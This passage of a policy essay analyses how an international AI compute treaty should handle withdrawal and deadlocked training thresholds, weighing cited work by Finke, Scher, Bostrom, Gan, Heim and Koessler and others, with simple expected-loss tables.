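Finke recommends a clause of this kind with four months' notice. A country outside the treaty that has been far behind might obtain enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begin building a data centre for them. Finke argues that the parties should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile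 of the 86 notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's data.

The figure depends on how high the cap is. Finke assumes a cap that takes roughly a whole frontier data centre to reach. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower cap of 10^24 FLOP. On their estimates, about 100 H100 chips, which cost some $3 million in 2025, could reach it in four months. A country outside the treaty could do that without building anything unusual. With a cap this low, no notice period would be short enough to help, so the parties would have to rely on controlling chip sales or persuading the country to join.

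A short notice period for withdrawal also weakens a harsh default. Suppose a lower cap takes effect six months after a failed vote. If the treaty requires four months' notice, a government that gives notice on the day of the vote can leave two months before the lower cap takes effect. If the treaty required twelve months' notice, that government would be bound by the lower cap for six months, and its rivals would have longer to persuade it to stay.

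A treaty could reconcile the two aims by setting a twelve-month period, with a four-month period applying only if inspectors or an agreed panel confirmed that a country outside the treaty was building the capacity to overtake the parties.

### What would make leaving a compute treaty worthwhile

A state that leaves a treaty gains most if its rivals stay bound. When one party withdraws from a treaty with many members, the others normally keep their obligations. But if the United States or China left, the other would probably leave too, so each has to choose between the cap and a race in which neither is bound. Drafters can make this explicit with a clause that releases the other parties on the day a leading state's withdrawal takes effect.

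The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI also affects the risk of withdrawal, though it is hard to say in which direction. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With a gap that small, China might hope to overtake the United States by preparing in secret and then leaving the treaty, and the United States might leave first because it feared this. A gap of several years would make a Chinese withdrawal less promising, but it might also convince the American government that it would win a race and did not need the treaty.

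Control over access to chips is probably the strongest leverage the parties could have over one another. If members agreed to sell advanced chips and the equipment to make them only to other members, leaving would seriously harm any country that imports them. The threat of losing access would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and it would weaken against China as its own production improved. Finke mentions proposals for a stronger version, in which the parties jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. Leaving would then achieve little, but a government that feared being cut off unfairly might never sign.

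Withdrawal would normally end inspections too. The departing state could then train in secret, and it would no longer learn from inspections what its rivals were doing. Some treaties keep certain duties in force after a member leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws (Huikuri, 2023). A compute treaty could require a departing state to admit inspectors for two more years to any data centre it had built as a member. The state might refuse, but that would warn the remaining members.

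### Features that reduce withdrawal, and what they cost

| Feature | Why a state might stay | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A right to object to a new cap | It can keep the old cap without leaving | Its developers may train larger models than everyone else's |
| Small, regular cuts | No single cut is worth leaving over | The cap may fall more slowly than training methods improve |
| Compensation | It gains something by accepting the cut | Others must pay, and more states may threaten to leave |
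| Loss of chip supplies on withdrawal | Leaving becomes expensive | Cautious governments may not join, and the strongest can ignore the threat |
| A minimum period of membership | It cannot leave in response to an early dispute | Governments may hesitate to sign |

The whaling treaty's right to object kept Norway inside the International Whaling Commission, where it still reports its catches. But a state that objects to a new limit is free of it altogether and sets its own. Under a compute treaty, a state that objected to a cut from 10^24 to 3.3 x 10^23 FLOP should remain bound by the old threshold of 10^24 and by every duty to report and admit inspectors. The treaty should also prohibit a state from leaving and rejoining with a reservation, as Iceland did with the whaling treaty.

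Even this weaker right to object is risky between two rivals. If China objected to a cut, the United States would be unlikely to accept a cap three times lower than China's, so it would object too and the cut would fail. The right therefore suits smaller parties better than the two leading ones.

Compensation and small steps have helped with HFCs, but money is less likely to persuade a government that sees AI as a matter of national power. Access to something it cannot easily get elsewhere, such as advanced chips for running approved models, might be more persuasive.

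A minimum period before withdrawal mainly delays a state's exit. Under the Paris Agreement, a state had to wait three years before it could give the required year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020, and a new president brought it back within months. Three years is a long time in AI, however, and a government that felt trapped for that long might secretly break the cap instead.

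These features also determine how harsh a default can be. In the earlier two-state example, the permissive state would leave rather than accept a cap of 10^23 FLOP, because it considered leaving no worse than a cap of 3 x 10^24. If losing its chip supply made leaving as bad as a cap of 10^23, it would have no reason to leave. Drafters should therefore settle the consequences of withdrawal first, then choose a default that even the state most tempted to leave would prefer to withdrawing.

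## Whether a deadlocked threshold should drift tighter or looser

Even among defaults that no party would leave the treaty over, drafters have to choose whether the capability a cap permits should shrink, hold steady or grow during a deadlock. The cap's number is a poor guide to which is happening, because as training methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models.

### The case for erring low

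Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They prefer a conservative threshold because one set too high could do immense harm, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

They also explain why governments should not wait to stop. A limit on training works only if it takes effect before somebody trains the dangerous model. After that, governments would have to control how people run the model too, which requires more invasive inspections. If the model could do AI research, it might also find training methods efficient enough to make up for restrictions on chips. And the longer governments wait, the more chips they have to find.

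Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, formalize the case for caution. In their model, a company can learn about a new technology by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. Restraint now preserves the option to stop later if the evidence turns out to be bad. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the company may scale in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in.

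This supports starting with a low cap, but not lowering the permitted capability later. In the model, the cap limits the level of the technology and never falls. A compute cap could fall without lowering the permitted capability, provided it fell more slowly than training methods improved. The model also requires a regulator who keeps updating the cap, and deadlocked governments don't have one unless the treaty gives a technical body that power.

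### Which mistake lasts longer

Another argument for a low cap is that governments could correct it more easily than a high one. If the cap is too low, the United States and China lose the most, because they have the leading developers, and the draft treaty gives them the votes to raise it. If it is too high, cautious governments have to tighten a limit that companies have already built data centres and businesses around, and a dangerous model may already exist by then.

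The American budget caps fit this argument because Republicans and Democrats both wanted relief from them, but the whaling ban does not, because the governments that opposed whaling lost nothing by keeping the limits at zero. A limit that is too tight is therefore easy to loosen only if it hurts everyone whose vote is needed. China might want to keep a low cap if it held back American developers more than Chinese ones. Finke also expects that some groups might work to keep an AI agreement in place after development had become safe.

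A cap can also prevent people from discovering that it is too low, because nobody may train the models that regulators would need to test. Researchers could still study smaller models, but governments would have to judge how far the results applied to larger ones. Under a trigger, regulators can test the models above the threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommend raising it if those tests consistently find little risk.

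### The case for a looser number

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious case against delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

In Bostrom's simplest comparison, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it goes well. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumed gain. If success extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

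Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. Many of the results favour developing advanced AI quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop development much earlier than such a pause would.

These calculations count only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be justified if those generations count. Even for people alive now, the case for speed depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save lives on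 balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would have serious drawbacks, but they think racing to build superintelligence would be worse. Under the treaty, the parties would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections could leak sensitive information, and the United States would give up its lead.

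The case for raising a threshold is more modest. Heim and Koessler write that the direction in which a threshold should move "is not obvious". More efficient training is a reason to lower it. But regulators may learn that the models above it are harmless, society may become better at defending itself, and cheaper computation may bring start-ups and academics under rules meant for large companies. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, and think it might even need to rise.

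Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's trigger from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and then normally by four to five times a year, in line with the growth of frontier training runs. They accept lowering it only as a last resort. A lower trigger would burden small developers and research institutions and take up regulators' time.

A regulator with limited staff has good reason to examine fewer models in depth, but less reason to stop requiring reports on the others, because it can read many short reports in the time it takes to evaluate one model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers above the threshold have to notify the Commission and also carry out evaluations, so raising the threshold removes both duties for models that fall below the new level. A treaty could set a separate threshold for each duty, so that the one for evaluations could rise without ending notification.

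### Critics who doubt that the number measures danger

Some critics think compute thresholds won't work well whether they tighten or loosen. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only has to be a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine. They think it should generally not decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs. Precautionary restrictions can depend on it, but regulators should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary. This is a good defence of a trigger, but it is less useful to supporters of a cap, which bans a training run because of its size alone. Those supporters can answer that nobody can test a model before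 it exists.

Some people who want to slow AI down have also proposed limits that don't depend on the size of a training run. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts advanced AI, proposes several for American companies. One would reserve 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The paper's ideal is a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. All of these limits require auditors inside the companies, and the risk limit also requires subjective judgements that a hostile or incompetent government could abuse.

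### A small expected-loss model

A simple model shows what the two sides need to disagree about. Suppose the parties must choose a higher or a lower cap as the default. Let p be the chance that the higher cap is too loose, D the expected damage for each year in force if it is, and L the years needed to lower it. Let C be the yearly loss from the lower cap if it is needlessly tight, and T the years needed to raise it.

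The expected loss is p × D × L from choosing the higher cap and (1 − p) × C × T from choosing the lower one.

The numbers below are invented. The expected damage of $1 trillion a year could represent a 5% yearly chance of a $20 trillion disaster.

| | Over-tight cap is corrected quickly | Over-tight cap is corrected slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the higher cap is too loose | 20% | 20% |
| Expected yearly damage if it is | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
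| Years needed to lower it | 4 | 4 |
| Yearly cost if the lower cap is too tight | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Years needed to raise it | 2 | 10 |
| Expected loss from the higher cap | $800 billion | $800 billion |
| Expected loss from the lower cap | $320 billion | $1.6 trillion |

The columns differ in only one assumption, which is how long governments take to raise a cap that is too tight. The lower cap is better if they take two years and the higher cap is better if they take ten, with the crossover at five years.

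Someone who takes extinction seriously would put the damage much higher. If D is $50 trillion a year, the lower cap is better unless governments would take more than 250 years to correct it. But someone who agrees with Bostrom would also put the cost of delay higher, because each year without superintelligence postpones cures. If C is then $10 trillion a year, the lower cap is again better only if correction would take less than five years. The time needed for correction therefore matters most when the two mistakes are about equally harmful. When one is far worse, the better cap is the one that avoids it.

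In the model, damage stops when governments correct the threshold. If the damage is permanent, D must also include all later years, which is another reason Scher and colleagues would choose the lower cap.

### Chips that accumulate under a cap

A cap on training does not stop companies from buying chips, because they also need chips to run models for customers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a figure of about four times as much computation for running models as for training them, and predicts that the share used for running them will grow. If the world's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, it would be almost 100 times larger after five years. If the cap then disappeared overnight, developers could train far larger models, using methods improved over those five years.

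In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models both the danger and a possible use of those extra chips. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months and that the laboratory normally spends half of it on making models more capable. A laboratory that starts a year late then needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow its original research path at the original speed. It could use the rest to catch up faster or to do more safety research.

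In one version of Gan's example, the laboratory studies safety first and then follows its original path. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Still, the example shows that stored-up computing power need not make a delay counterproductive, because what developers do when the limit rises matters more.

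A treaty should therefore raise a long-standing cap in steps, as Finke also envisages. If the cap started at 10^24 FLOP and tripled every six months, it would pass 10^26 after two and a half years. Inspectors could examine the new models at each step.

The extra chips also make cheating faster while the cap is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need only 5.74 months. The countries therefore have less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring.

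In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. If both countries did matching safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start. These durations depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. Even the longest is much shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project proposes in its plan for the United States and China.

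A rising cap would narrow the gap between the largest legal training run and the largest possible one, so cheating would bring less advantage, but it would also permit the models that a cautious government wanted to prevent. Limiting the growth in chips, or making inspections cheaper, would address the problem of cheating without permitting those models. Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke such a treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

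### Computation at use

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation each time somebody uses it. The model can then reason for longer, or produce many answers from which another program picks the best. This computation, called inference compute, does not count towards a training threshold.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that extra computation while a model is in use has made training thresholds an incomplete way to govern AI. Developers can also connect a model to tools and memory so that it works as an agent, or compress its abilities into a smaller model that runs on consumer hardware. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24, the cap in the draft treaty, because the developer adds computation at use.

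The evidence on how far this substitution can go has changed quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after the main training run could bring as much benefit as using up to 5 to 20 times the training computation, but they doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) described how capabilities kept improving even though some leading researchers thought pre-training was hitting a wall. By September 2026, Ansari rejected the claim that training computation determines capability at the frontier.

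Training computation still matters, and the largest runs have kept growing, but a threshold that counts only training computation misses more now than it did in 2023. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They think their treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could get worse if governments waited.

Lowering the threshold does little to solve the problem, and raising it would not help either. To offset a hundredfold substitution, the parties would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. This would ban a great deal of apparently harmless training and still not stop anyone from running existing models with more computation. Erben and colleagues similarly warn that drastically lowering thresholds in response to better post-training would overwhelm regulators without reliably finding the most advanced models.

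A treaty would need a separate limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies account for all their computing, including the models they run internally to speed up research. In its example, a company without a limit spends 66% of its computing on improving capabilities. Under a limit, it spends 20% on this and 51% on serving customers. The company would publish its figures regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat, though their basic version would be too easy to evade.

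Governments would be harder to check than companies. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict computation when models are used. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. A treaty between rival states would therefore be weakest at checking the governments' own use of models, where they have most reason to distrust one another.

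### When the threshold approaches ordinary computing

A falling cap eventually becomes hard to enforce. In 2024, CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model to any given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. A training run that cost $100 million would then cost $100,000. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think that doing so would be wrong even if it were possible.

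Their solution is to restrict research into more efficient methods, since a cap alone may not slow that research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations researchers could still have made under various compute caps. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even so, a low cap would reduce the benefit of advances that mainly help large training runs, as the transformer appears to.

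The difficulty of enforcement is therefore a reason to stop lowering the cap once it reaches the lowest level inspectors can check, because further cuts would mainly restrict developers who obey the law. It is not a good reason to let the cap rise from the start. Dangerous training becomes cheaper under either rule, but a falling cap gives governments a few more years to improve their defences. Heim and Koessler's argument about society adapting to AI becomes more important as those years pass.

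### Who gains from a low threshold

A cap favours companies that already own large models, because they can keep using them while new competitors are barred from training any of the same size. How long this advantage lasts depends on the default. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a newcomer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 after nearly six years under a frozen cap. If the cap fell to a third of its level each year, the newcomer would never match it. Established developers might therefore support a falling cap for commercial reasons. Public models reduce their advantage, because a newcomer can build a business on one without training its own.

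With a trigger, a low threshold hurts small developers more directly, since large companies can more easily afford lawyers and safety testers. Raising the trigger eases the burden on small developers, but it can also exempt a small company whose efficient model is as capable as a much larger model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* favors thresholds based more directly on what models can do, with training computation as one of several triggers for testing. This might suit the members of the Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, because the rule would also cover smaller rivals that had reached the same capabilities with less computation. But the argument for testing capabilities is sound whoever benefits, and Heim and Koessler also recommend such tests after a first filter based on computation.

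### Separate defaults for caps and triggers

Much of the dispute disappears if a treaty stops treating every threshold alike. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with training that nobody should do, while Erben and colleagues are concerned with which models regulators should examine. A treaty could use the following defaults during a deadlock:

| Rule | Default during a deadlock | Why |
|---|---|---|
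| Cap on training | Falls in small steps as methods improve, down to a level that inspectors can still enforce | Permitted capability stays roughly the same |
| Threshold for reporting | Stays at the same number | Governments keep hearing about new developers at little cost |
| Threshold for full evaluation | Rises with the largest training runs, if the treaty has no cap | Regulators have time to examine the most advanced models |

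For example, a treaty without a cap could require reports on runs above 10^25 FLOP and full evaluations above 10^26. If only the evaluation threshold rose fourfold a year, it would reach 1.6 x 10^27 after two years. A developer that then trained a model with 5 x 10^26 FLOP would have to report it, and the technical body could still evaluate it if the report was worrying.

A treaty with a cap has less reason to raise its trigger, because the largest legal runs cannot grow. In the draft treaty, inspectors supervise training between the trigger of 10^22 FLOP and the cap of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredfold range. If the cap fell by two-thirds each year and the trigger stayed fixed, that range would shrink to about elevenfold after two years, though more developers might be able to afford runs within it.

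Separating the rules works only if exceeding the trigger requires developers to provide information and nothing more. In the draft, either government can also block a training run that exceeds the trigger, so a government that wants a looser cap will also resist a lower trigger. Drafters could avoid this by requiring approval only for runs near the cap and reports for smaller runs above the trigger.

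The parties would also have to agree on what supervision is for, because a rising threshold gives early warning but does not cover every model above a certain level of capability.

The main disagreement over the cap remains. Holding capability constant would probably look too strict to a government that agreed with Bostrom and too lenient to one that believed today's models were already close to dangerous. Better evidence about safety research would not necessarily narrow the gap. In Gan's scenario, it takes 2.9 months to halve the danger if a laboratory devotes all its computing to safety, and about 17 months to bring the final model within the proposed risk limit. If safety research were half as productive, those 17 months would become almost three years. Scher and colleagues would treat slow progress as a reason to keep the cap for longer, whereas in most of Bostrom's cases very slow progress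 is a reason to go ahead sooner, because waiting would achieve so little.
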